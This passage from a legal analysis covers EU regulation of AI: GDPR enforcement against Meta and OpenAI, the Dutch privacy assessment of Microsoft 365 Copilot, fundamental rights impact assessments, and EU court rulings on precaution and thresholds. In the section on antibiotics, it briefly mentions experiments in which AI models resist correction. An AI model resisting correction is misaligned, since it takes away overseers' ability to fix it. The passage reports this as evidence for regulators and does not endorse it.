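The balance is also less convincing for people who appear in other people's posts. A parent may publish a child's photograph, or someone may mention a neighbour's illness, and the child or neighbour may not have an account through which Meta could notify them. Mondaq expects criticism because the court let Meta's interest prevail even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions. One exception covers information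 that people have clearly made public about themselves, but it does not apply to a neighbour whose illness someone else disclosed.

The judges also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. They held that combining means linking data about the same person, which Meta did not do when it put Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured training set. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree. Because the case was urgent, they could not ask the European Commission for its view or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

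### What followed the judgment

Hamburg's data protection authority had opened its own urgent proceedings shortly before the ruling. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that the authority intended to bar Meta for at least three months from training on data about people in Germany. The authority dropped this plan after the ruling, as the lawyer Flemming Moos noted in a conference talk (Moos (2025), in *Update Datenschutz*). Meta began training on 27 May.

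The judgment decided only the request for an injunction. The court made a summary assessment, as is usual in urgent cases, so a court that heard full evidence on Meta's safeguards could still decide differently. By then Meta would already have trained on the data, and removing one person's posts from a trained model is much harder than leaving them out of the training data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a legal basis for AI training to the GDPR. This proposal was separate from the one that became the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The federation of German consumer organisations (VZBV) commissioned a study of the draft, *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, which found serious defects.

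### Fast action without a threshold

These cases moved much faster than the challenges to passenger screening and welfare-fraud scoring, where six years or more passed between the law and the judgment. The GDPR already applied when ChatGPT appeared, and the authorities could investigate on their own initiative. In August 2024 the Irish authority also went to court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, X had agreed by September to stop permanently.

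No authority needed to measure a model's capabilities or training compute. The Garante has also banned DeepSeek's service in Italy, although DeepSeek-V3 is below the AI Act's compute threshold. The ban does not stop anyone from downloading the model and running it on their own computer.

Even under the one-stop-shop rule, Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, as the Tribunale di Roma noted. These measures can last up to three months. That can delay a model's release, but it is too little time to decide whether the model is safe.

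### Dangerous capabilities without personal data

The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data. The imagined model that finds software flaws could learn its skill from program code, manuals and technical papers. These contain programmers' names and email addresses, so the GDPR would probably apply to the training. Removing every name and email address would solve most of the developer's data protection problems, and the model would be just as good at finding flaws. The same is true of a model that learned from biology papers how to make a pathogen more contagious.

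The GDPR may stop applying once training is over. In the EDPB's view, a model is anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If operating such a model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Authorities have disagreed about how often models are anonymous. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models do not contain personal data, but Pesch (2025) reports that it gave up this view at the Cologne hearing.

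A chatbot that a company runs for the public nearly always processes some personal data, because users have accounts and write about themselves. A data protection authority could therefore find grounds to suspend a dangerous chatbot, but those grounds might have nothing to do with the danger. None of the Garante's nine conditions concerned help with hacking or weapons. OpenAI could restore the service by changing its notices, forms and sign-up process, without changing the model's abilities.

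### How far security and design duties reach

The GDPR also imposes duties that go beyond data collection. Articles 24, 25 and 32 require companies to design and secure their processing according to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's "rights and freedoms", a phrase that covers more than privacy. Companies must also carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing. In its opinion, the EDPB mentions risks to people's safety from the malicious use of a model, and tells authorities to consider whether a developer has limited uses such as deepfakes, phishing and other fraud. On this view, if a provider did nothing to prevent misuse, its interests could be outweighed by those of the people whose data it processes.

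This argument works well when an attack uses information about the victim, as when a chatbot turns someone's scraped posts into a convincing phishing message. It also has some force for model theft. If a thief could extract personal data from a stolen model, the theft would be a data breach, and the developer would have a duty to guard against it. But the required level of security would depend on the harm to the people whose data was exposed. A model that could reveal a few telephone numbers might need only modest protection under the GDPR, even if it could also help to shut down a power grid. The Code of Practice instead bases its minimum security level on how capable the attacker is.

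The argument is weakest when a user asks how to culture a pathogen such as a virus. The request may be personal data, since it belongs to an account, and an authority could argue that answering it endangers other people's lives. However, Article 25 requires measures that implement data protection principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, and refusing to answer does not obviously serve any of these principles.

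The Garante applied these duties much more narrowly. It used Articles 24 and 25 to address the missing age checks, and much of its reasoning concerned whether teenagers had their parents' permission to make a valid contract with OpenAI. The Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision without considering whether this use of the articles was correct.

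## Impact assessments: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Article 27 and the Council of Europe's method

Authorities acted against OpenAI and Meta only after the companies had released a product or announced a plan. An impact assessment should find problems before an organisation starts using a product. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and plan how to reduce them. If the risk would remain high, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it begins processing.

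The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, often the customer rather than the software company. A single school has little chance of finding out what Microsoft does with its data, so Dutch public bodies share the work. SURF, an IT cooperative, assesses software for education and research. SLM, the strategic supplier management office in the Ministry of Justice, does the same for central government and negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

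### Testing Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. It runs on OpenAI's large language models and can search an institution's documents and email. In December 2024 SURF published a DPIA of the paid version for education, carried out with outside privacy experts. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the 213-page document listed four high risks and seven lesser ones.

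The assessors supplemented Microsoft's documentation with their own tests. For a later update, the consultancy Privacy Company intercepted the network traffic between Copilot and Microsoft and found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports about how someone uses the software. It also tested Copilot's answers. In one example from PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, Copilot answered a question about international data transfers with five recent scientific papers. The papers had different titles, but Copilot gave the same source for all five, one of ten articles in the test library.

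Two of the high risks concerned secrecy. SURF could not establish what personal data Microsoft collected about the use of Copilot, and users who asked for their own data received "incomplete and incomprehensible" answers, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). A third concerned how long Microsoft kept diagnostic data. The fourth was that Copilot could produce false or incomplete statements about people, such as a professor or a politician, and that users would trust those statements.

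SLM's memo to Dutch government bodies, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. The assessors rated the risks as high because they could not rule out that Microsoft misused people's data, although they had not shown that it did. The judges in the SyRI case similarly held missing evidence against the Dutch state. SLM concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, although small pilots could continue. SURF advised schools and universities against using Copilot.

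### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's response came in a letter from a chief technology officer, Aleš Holeček, which Belghmidi, in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, published on the company's Dutch website. The letter set a deadline of 4 April 2025 for steps on all four risks. Its stated purpose was to enable SLM "to advise positively to its constituents". Microsoft later announced that it had finished ahead of the deadline. In September 2025 Privacy Company published new ratings:

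| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what data Microsoft collects | More detailed documentation of data types and purposes | Low |
| Incomplete answers to people who request their data | A promised reading guide, and an explanation of why some fields were empty | Low |
| Long storage of diagnostic data | A general limit of 18 months | Medium |
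| False or incomplete personal data in answers | Information about its AI principles, and planned changes to the interface | Medium |

The seven lesser risks were also low, so the total was two medium and nine low risks. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended caution instead.

Microsoft kept its promise on storage, but the rating fell only to medium because the assessors considered 18 months too long. Detailed records over that period could identify someone even without names. To address false statements, Microsoft promised to add "friction" to the interface so that users would check the answers, but it had not done so by September 2025. It argued that responsibility for accuracy was shared. According to de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, customers must teach their staff that Copilot predicts text and should not replace their own decisions.

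Copilot's filters created a further difficulty. They block harmful content and stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of workplace messages. Such a filter can protect workers, but it can also remove correct information from an answer about a person without the customer noticing. Microsoft had published four sentences about the purpose of the workplace filter. The assessors wanted better documentation and a way to adjust or switch off the filters.

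Much of the remaining work fell to the customers. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) states that the low ratings apply only if institutions follow its recommendations. They must write a policy on generative AI, block Copilot's access to Bing, check the quality of its output and decide which tasks it may do. They must also control who can open which files. Copilot uses each employee's existing permissions, so if a personnel file has been open to all staff by mistake for years, Copilot can find it for any employee who asks a relevant question.

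SLM and SURF reassessed Copilot in 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written on Microsoft's behalf, reported in May that the two organisations had not changed their advice and that the same two medium risks remained. Accuracy was still a problem seventeen months after the first assessment, probably because it depends on the language model itself, whereas Microsoft could shorten a storage period or rewrite its documentation without changing how the model generates text.

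The assessment covered a limited set of harms. Microsoft does not sell this version to people under 18, so the assessors did not examine risks to children. None of the four high risks concerned help with hacking or weapons. A university that followed every recommendation would learn a good deal about Microsoft's telemetry but very little about what an attacker could do with the model.

### A rights assessment that SLM stopped

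SLM also tried to assess Copilot's effects on rights other than privacy. It used the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the Dutch government in 2021. The AI Act did not require the assessment, but SLM wanted experience with the method.

The fundamental rights part of the FRAIA works like a court's proportionality test carried out in advance. A team identifies the right an algorithm affects, any specific law that applies and the algorithm's aim, then follows the same steps as a judge.

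SLM stopped before finishing the assessment. It found the method less suitable for a general-purpose system and decided to look for additional methods and for guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator. The memo calls the stop temporary and refers only to the "specific nature and complexity" of this type of AI. The steps of the FRAIA suggest a more precise reason, which is that a proportionality test needs an aim and Copilot has no single one. A program that scores welfare claimants is meant to find fraud, so a team can ask whether checking fewer records would find nearly as much. An official may use Copilot to summarise the minutes of a meeting, draft a letter refusing a residence permit or compare two candidates for promotion, and each use affects different rights to a different degree.

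A team could instead assess each use separately, and SLM advised public bodies to start thinking about which uses they wanted. This approach would work for planned uses, such as drafting permit letters, but it would miss the uses employees invent themselves, which are the most likely to cause surprises. The AI Act's lawmakers faced the same problem with tiers based on intended purpose.

### Who must do an Article 27 assessment

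Article 27 of the AI Act will make a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some deployers of high-risk systems. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The text in the European Commission's *Article 27* covers two groups:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

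The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services. A private hospital or housing association may therefore be covered.

Many deployers are outside both groups. If a ministry and a supermarket chain buy the same hiring tool, one that marks down applicants with foreign names, only the ministry must carry out an assessment before using it. The duty also does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as software that detects tumours in scans. If a provider uses the exit in Article 6(3) to take its system out of the high-risk class, its customers have no duty under Article 27 either. FRA has called for a clear and narrow application of this exit to prevent loopholes.

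For catastrophic risk, the most important exception in Article 27 is the one for high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure. Because of it, a public company that uses AI as a safety component in a power grid does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The system's provider still has to manage the risks under Article 9. But a long power failure could kill people in hospitals and homes, and the grid operator probably knows better than the provider which of them depend on the grid.

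Article 27 does not bind developers of general-purpose models in that role. OpenAI would have to do an Article 27 assessment only if it became a deployer in one of the two groups, for example by using its own model to decide who receives credit. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess systemic risks under Article 55 and, if they signed the Code of Practice, report on them to the AI Office.

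### What the assessment contains

The deployer must describe:

1. the processes in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

A city that wants AI to judge applications for housing benefit would explain when its staff see the system's recommendation, and state that the system will process every application for the next two years. It would identify groups such as recent immigrants and people with disabilities, and the risk that the system misreads foreign documents and so rejects people who qualify. It would name the staff who check the recommendations, and set out how applicants can complain and how the city will switch back to manual decisions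 if the error rate rises.

The six items of Article 27 cover how the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and what the deployer will do about it, but not whether the deployer should use it at all. A city could answer all six honestly without considering whether two more caseworkers would solve the same problem with less risk. If the system processes personal data, as nearly all such systems do, the city may also need a DPIA, which must address necessity and proportionality. Article 27 provides for the rights assessment to complement the DPIA, so the city would assess necessity under the GDPR, mainly in relation to data.

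For the fourth item, the deployer has to take into account information from the system's provider. Experience with Copilot suggests that this information will often be too limited. SURF represented a country's universities, hired specialists and intercepted network traffic, but still could not find out everything Microsoft collected. A small city filling in a questionnaire will have to accept most of what the provider tells it. If the provider built its system on another company's general-purpose model, it may not have the information either.

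The city must send its results to the national market surveillance authority before the first use. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not require publication. In similar cases the city may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one from the provider. This saves work when fifty cities buy the same system for the same purpose, but a mistake in the first assessment can spread to all fifty. The city must update the information if it considers that something has changed, so an emergent risk enters the assessment only after someone at the city notices it.

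### The draft template and the use of scores

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use, and an explanatory notice. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA, and it follows the order of the six items. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. It also asks for deployers willing to test the draft on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December 2026. The final version will be available as an online tool, which should make it easy to fill in.

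Making the assessment easy to complete is a sensible aim for a city with few lawyers, but it can conflict with careful thought. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to emphasise that the main purpose of the assessments is to prevent violations, and to require that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or ask for help. Article 27 itself sets no requirement for assessors' expertise. ENNHRI also called for transparency, effective remedies and public consultation on the template. The current consultation meets the last of these demands.

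A deployer also needs a way to decide which risks are serious. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a method for EU-funded researchers. The note is expert advice, not official EU guidance, but the Commission's research department published it. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains that the method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

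The ban on averaging matters more than it may seem. Suppose a city rates its system's effects on four rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). The system discriminates severely, which counts as 4, but has little effect on privacy, free expression or property, which count as 1 each:

average = (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75

An average of 1.75 makes the system look fairly harmless. Adding more unaffected rights would lower the average further without making the victims of discrimination any better off. Separate ratings keep the 4 visible and avoid the arbitrary numbers that reversed the order of two risks in the earlier example.

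### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe chose a method without fixed tiers. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that signed that day. A signature alone does not bind a state. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

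Article 16 of the convention requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should take account of the context, the severity and probability of the effects, and the views of people whom the system may affect. They should continue throughout the life of a system and, where appropriate, include testing before its first use. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not list high-risk uses or set a compute threshold.

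These duties apply whatever class a model belongs to, so in principle the convention can cover a new danger sooner than a list can. But while governments must apply its rules to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, they have a choice for other private work, including most of what frontier developers do. They can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in some other way. Activities that protect national security interests are exempt. The EU intends to implement the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so EU ratification would probably add few new duties for developers in Europe.

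### Ranking harms with HUDERIA

The convention does not prescribe an assessment method, but in November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a voluntary one called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment). A team first studies the system's purpose, design and setting, and considers whether AI is suitable at all. It consults people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms, and writes a plan to avoid or reduce them or, failing that, to repair the damage or compensate the victims. The team repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

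The team ranks harms by four factors. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, and scope is how many people it affects. Reversibility is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position. Probability is how likely the harm is to happen.

Two harms can be equally likely and affect the same number of people, but the one that is harder to reverse deserves more effort to prevent. Suppose an error in a benefits program leaves 1,000 families without money for a month. The city can reverse most of the harm by paying them back, unless they have lost their homes in the meantime.

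Reversibility is especially useful for assessing catastrophic risk. If the imagined model that finds software flaws were used to attack hospitals, the scale and scope of the harm could be large, and the deaths would be irreversible. A team using HUDERIA would have to record all of this even if it thought the attack improbable. Article 27 requires deployers to identify "specific risks of harm" but not to consider whether the harm could be reversed.

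HUDERIA is less helpful for estimating probability. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance that an attacker will use a new model to shut down a hospital, and consulting the public will not produce them. The method also does not set what probability is too high when the harm is irreversible. Two careful teams could therefore agree on the scale, scope and reversibility of a harm and still disagree about whether to release the model.

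### Do assessments change decisions?

Critics often call impact assessments box-ticking, meaning that an organisation fills in the form after deciding to go ahead. FRA found some support for this in a 2020 study. It interviewed about 100 officials, company employees and experts about their use of AI, most of them in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. The organisations tested their systems before using them, but mainly for technical performance, and they rarely considered fundamental rights other than data protection. Interviews cannot show how common a practice is across Europe, and the study predates the AI Act, but organisations that have never assessed effects on other rights will probably find the first form difficult. In later research on high-risk AI, FRA (2025) warned of profound effects on rights where officials use such systems to decide who gets benefits or asylum,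 and again asked for clear guidance on how to assess them.

Canada has tried to make the result of an assessment harder to ignore. Since 2020 most federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions. The questionnaire produces a percentage score that puts the system in one of four levels, each with fixed duties. A system that scores 55%, for example, is at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has taken enough precautions, it receives a 15% deduction, which would move this system down to level II, where the system may decide alone. The Canadian example shows that an impact assessment can itself sort systems into risk tiers.

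The Canadian method's weakness is that departments score themselves. A department slightly above the limit has a reason to describe its precautions generously, because a few points can determine whether it has to pay for human reviewers.

The Dutch assessments of Microsoft products are the clearest evidence that an assessment can change a product. In November 2018, before the Copilot assessment, the Ministry of Justice published a DPIA of the diagnostic data that Microsoft collected through Office and concluded that the software did not meet all GDPR requirements. Microsoft had agreed on an improvement plan before publication and promised to modify its products, according to the Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019). In 2019 Microsoft gave administrators new settings to limit the diagnostic data that Office sends.

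It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft would have done anyway. There is no otherwise similar country without an assessment to compare with, and other regulators and customers were also pressing the company. But Microsoft's letter on Copilot addresses each of SLM's four concerns and sets a date for each, so it is reasonable to credit the assessment with at least the timing. Microsoft made the changes for all its commercial customers, so the Dutch assessment also improved the product for organisations that had never carried out their own.

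SURF and SLM had advantages that most deployers under Article 27 will lack. They employed specialists who could test the product, they published what they found, and they advised so many customers that a negative result could cost Microsoft sales. A city that assesses a system on its own can refuse to buy it, but its refusal may have little effect on the provider. Cities would have more influence if they assessed systems jointly, as Dutch universities do, and the rule that lets deployers reuse earlier assessments would make this easier.

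Even a powerful group of customers can influence only what a developer wants to sell them. The European Court of Human Rights has treated prior studies of environmental hazards as part of a state's duty to protect people living nearby, whether or not they are customers. Patients are in a similar position if an attacker could use a model to shut down their hospital. They have no contract with its developer, and no deployer's assessment would cover the attacker's use of the model.

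## Antibiotics in animal feed and Amazon's user count: how EU courts review precaution and thresholds

Companies have fundamental rights too, and can ask a court to find that a risk rule burdens them disproportionately. Pfizer tried this in a case about animal feed and lost in 2002, and Amazon tried it in a case about online shopping and lost in 2025. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, decided both cases. It hears companies' cases against EU institutions before any appeal to the Court of Justice, so a developer's challenge to the AI Act's compute threshold would probably start there.

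### An antibiotic that nobody had proved dangerous

For many years farmers mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed because the animals then grew faster and ate less. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to people, making the same drugs or related ones unreliable as treatments. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's governments, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, brought parallel cases against the ban. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), nobody had yet proved a link between the additives and resistance in humans.

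The Council even acted against the conclusions of its own experts. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, although the veterinary report it relied on found no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and considered the Danish data too weak to justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Denmark then sent a new study on live rats, but the committee replied only that it contained no new information. The Council still banned the drug as an interim measure, which it could reconsider after more research.

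Pfizer and Alpharma argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic goal of "zero risk" and put politics before science. The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which allowed it to act without waiting for proof. The EU treaties make this principle a basis of environmental policy, and the judges held that it also covers measures to protect human health in other fields, such as farming.

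### What the judges required

The judges held that an authority may not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. It also may not act on conjecture. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that a risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time", even if its reality and extent have not been proven.

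The authority must therefore obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allow. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, it may still act, at very short notice if necessary. It may also reject its experts' advice, but its reasons must be at least as scientific as theirs. The judges explained that scientists on a committee have no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, so they cannot decide how much risk society should accept. The institutions decide that, and may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it is reversible and whether it might appear only later. A court intervenes only if they make a manifest error, misuse their powers or clearly exceed their discretion.

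Pfizer's scientific objections failed under this standard. It argued that resistant bacteria caused infections only in patients with weak immune systems, and that new antibiotics could treat them. The judges replied that protecting especially vulnerable patients is a valid aim, and that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from. Because they regarded resistance as "virtually irreversible", they also found it reasonable to protect drugs that doctors still seldom used. The institutions had three scientific studies suggesting a link and did not have to wait for a definitive study.

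The judges applied their procedural conditions less strictly than they had stated them. The scientific committee gave no reasons for its remark about the rat study, so the remark did not count as a scientific opinion, and the Council had no proper expert advice on its newest evidence. The judges excused this because the institutions already had the committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments. There was no specific opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the judges accepted that the Council could ban it based on research into other antibiotics in its class.

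Segnana approves of the result, arguing that politicians rather than scientists should decide whether an uncertain risk is acceptable. This argument is persuasive as long as the duty to consult scientists has some force. If judges excuse gaps too readily, an authority can decide first and gather scientific evidence afterwards.

For frontier models, the ban on conjecture would separate dangers supported by some evidence from dangers nobody has yet identified. A regulator worried about hacking can cite tests in which a model exploits software flaws, without waiting for an attack on a hospital. One worried about loss of control might cite experiments in which models resist correction, though a court could find it harder to judge what these imply about real use. No regulator can produce data on an emergent risk before anyone has noticed it, so the precautionary principle could more easily justify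 a duty to look for such risks than a ban based on them. Evaluations under the AI Act may also supply the evidence a regulator would need for a later restriction.

### Amazon and the 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on online platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Their operators must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay a supervisory fee. They must also offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling. The Commission designated Amazon's store as one of these platforms in April 2023. Amazon argued that the rule was unlawful for marketplaces, but did not dispute its user count.

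Amazon's main claim concerned the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU Charter. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court agreed that the duties interfere with this freedom, because they can be expensive, affect how a company organises itself and require complex technical solutions. In deciding whether the interference was justified, the court would find against lawmakers only if the rule was "manifestly inappropriate", because they had made political, economic and social choices that required complex assessments.

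This standard is much more lenient than the one for fingerprints or passenger records, where an interference with private life had to be strictly necessary. The judges held that the DSA's rule would not be unlawful even if lawmakers could have chosen a less restrictive one. A company challenging a rule over its cost therefore has a much harder case than a citizen challenging surveillance.

Amazon argued that systemic risk arises only in sectors like banking, where one bank's failure can spread to others, whereas marketplaces do not depend on one another. The judges answered that the DSA addresses risks to society that could affect a large part of the population. Amazon also said that its advertisements and customer reviews were mostly about products, so they posed little danger to elections or public health. But its own advertising terms prohibited political campaigning, discriminatory content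 and deceptive claims. The judges took these terms as a sign that people could use the store to spread such material.

Amazon proposed that lawmakers could instead have judged each platform by its social and economic effects, or let a company above the user threshold prove that it was an exception, as the Digital Markets Act does. Both rules would have been milder. The Commission had considered case-by-case criteria before proposing the DSA, but rejected them as slower, more expensive and less certain. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost. The judges held that individual assessments would have delayed the duties and used up resources that the Commission needed for supervision.

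Amazon's argument about cost failed partly for lack of evidence. The company complained of complex changes to its computer systems but did not estimate what they would cost. The judges added that consumer protection can justify even significant losses for some companies. It also did not matter whether the Commission had underestimated the costs in its impact assessment, because such an assessment does not bind lawmakers.

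The judges also rejected claims based on property, commercial expression and confidentiality. Amazon still owned its store under the duties, and the judges considered the limits on its expression and business secrets justified.

### Why the line did not violate equal treatment

Equal treatment requires lawmakers to treat comparable situations alike and different ones differently, unless they have an objective reason not to. When they have broad discretion, a court will reject only a distinction that is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. Amazon objected both to the companies the DSA grouped it with and to those the DSA left out.

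Amazon argued that a shop should not have the same duties as a social network. The judges replied that large marketplaces can cause several of the same risks, including the spread of illegal content. Amazon then said that illegal goods were more common on small marketplaces, which escaped the extra duties. The judges answered that a large marketplace exposes more people when something goes wrong, and that effective past checks do not rule out future failures.

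Amazon also pointed out that a platform used by most people in one small country could still have fewer than 45 million users. The judges found such a platform less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. This answer is weak for national elections, because a much smaller platform could disrupt one, but it was enough under the lenient standard. Amazon also compared itself with retailers that sell only their own goods online. The judges rejected the comparison because a retailer knows what it publishes, while millions of outside sellers use Amazon's store and the law often exempts the platform from liability for what they post.

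Zalando, a German fashion retailer that also hosts other sellers, disputed its user count rather than the threshold. It estimated its relevant users at about 30 million, based on those sellers' share of sales, but could not show which visitors had seen only its own products. Pingen (2025), in *GC*, reports that Zalando lost in September 2025, with more than 83 million people counted as exposed to the other sellers' products. A company that wants a lower figure therefore needs records to support it.

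Legal scholars are still discussing what the Amazon judgment settled. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) responds to a DSA Observatory post that criticised Stanescu's earlier paper on systemic risk. The judges' central finding on systemic risk was that lawmakers made no manifest error in thinking that large marketplaces may pose such risks, not that Amazon does pose them.

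### Complying while the case continues

Neither Pfizer nor Amazon secured a lasting suspension of the rules while it waited for a judgment. The Court of First Instance (1999) announced that its president had refused to suspend the antibiotics ban, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish the advertising archive, but the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. By the dates in Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Amazon waited more than 28 months for its judgment. An AI developer that waited that long might no longer be selling the model in dispute.

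The Amazon judgment is not final. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February 2026. The Commission also appealed, although it had won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions through a "plea of illegality", a claim that a decision is invalid because the law behind it is invalid. Both appeals concern points of law, and the Commission's could affect how developers challenge the AI Act.

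### Analysis: a developer just above the compute threshold

The following case is invented. A European company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.75 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^25

The model is 5% above the threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. A rival trains a model of the same size on 16 trillion tokens, uses 9.6 × 10^24 operations and avoids the presumption. The company considers this unfair.

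The developer would first need a decision to challenge, because a company can challenge an EU law directly only under narrow conditions. Pfizer and Alpharma met those conditions because the ban had cut short procedures in which they had legal guarantees. The developer could instead ask the Commission to treat its model as an exception, and sue if the Commission refused. Like Amazon, it could then argue that the rule behind the decision was unlawful. If the Commission wins its appeal, the developer might still be able to challenge the threshold in Article 51, but not the duties in Article 55 in the same case.

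The two thresholds differ in ways that would help each side:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Average monthly users in the EU | Operations used in training |
| Link to harm | More users means more people exposed | More computation often means a more capable model |
| Exceptions above the line | None | Possible if the model's capabilities justify one |
| Designation below the line | Not possible | Possible |
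| Changing the line | When the EU's population changes by at least 5% | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |

The developer's best argument is that computation is a much less direct measure of risk than the number of users. A platform with twice as many users can expose twice as many people to a dangerous product, but a model with twice the training compute need not be twice as dangerous. The developer could cite DeepSeek-V3, which achieved strong results with relatively little computation. Hacker and colleagues add that a compute threshold may cover expensive models with little role in society and miss smaller ones built into critical infrastructure. The developer could also object that the Commission has left the threshold unchanged.

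The Commission could reply that any numerical threshold separates nearly identical cases. Amazon's equal-treatment claim failed even though the user threshold had no exceptions, and the AI Act already gives developers the chance Amazon wanted to rebut the presumption. The AI Act's threshold is also easy to check in advance, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The antibiotics cases also help the Commission, because the judges accepted a complete ban despite gaps in the evidence and allowed a ban on one drug based largely on research into its class. Article 55 of the AI Act is less restrictive than a ban, since it lets a developer sell its model if it assesses and reduces the risks.

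The developer would also have difficulty relying on recent evidence. In Alpharma, the judges assessed the ban on the facts that were or should have been available when the Council adopted it. A court that applied this rule to the threshold would look mainly at what lawmakers knew in 2024, when few models exceeded 10^25 operations. Evidence from 2026 would be more useful for challenging the Commission's refusal to grant an exception, since that decision would date from 2026.

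A challenge to the refusal therefore has a better chance than a challenge to the threshold itself, which would probably fail. Lawmakers' discretion to set a general rule does not free officials from examining each case properly. In Alpharma, the judges described a duty to "examine carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of the individual case, and considered this especially important when an authority acts on incomplete science. The Commission would still have some discretion, since Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have it over complex, evidence-based assessments that a court could not make better in hindsight. But if the developer submitted thorough tests and the Commission answered only that the model was above the threshold, the refusal would be vulnerable.

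The most important fact would be how the model compares with the most advanced models at the time of the decision. The developer has a good case for an exception if the model is far behind them at hacking, biology and autonomous work, and independent evaluators confirm this after trying to bring out its full abilities. If the model nearly matches them, exceeding the threshold only slightly does not help the developer. It would also matter whether the Commission had granted exceptions to similar models, because it would then need a reason to treat this one differently.

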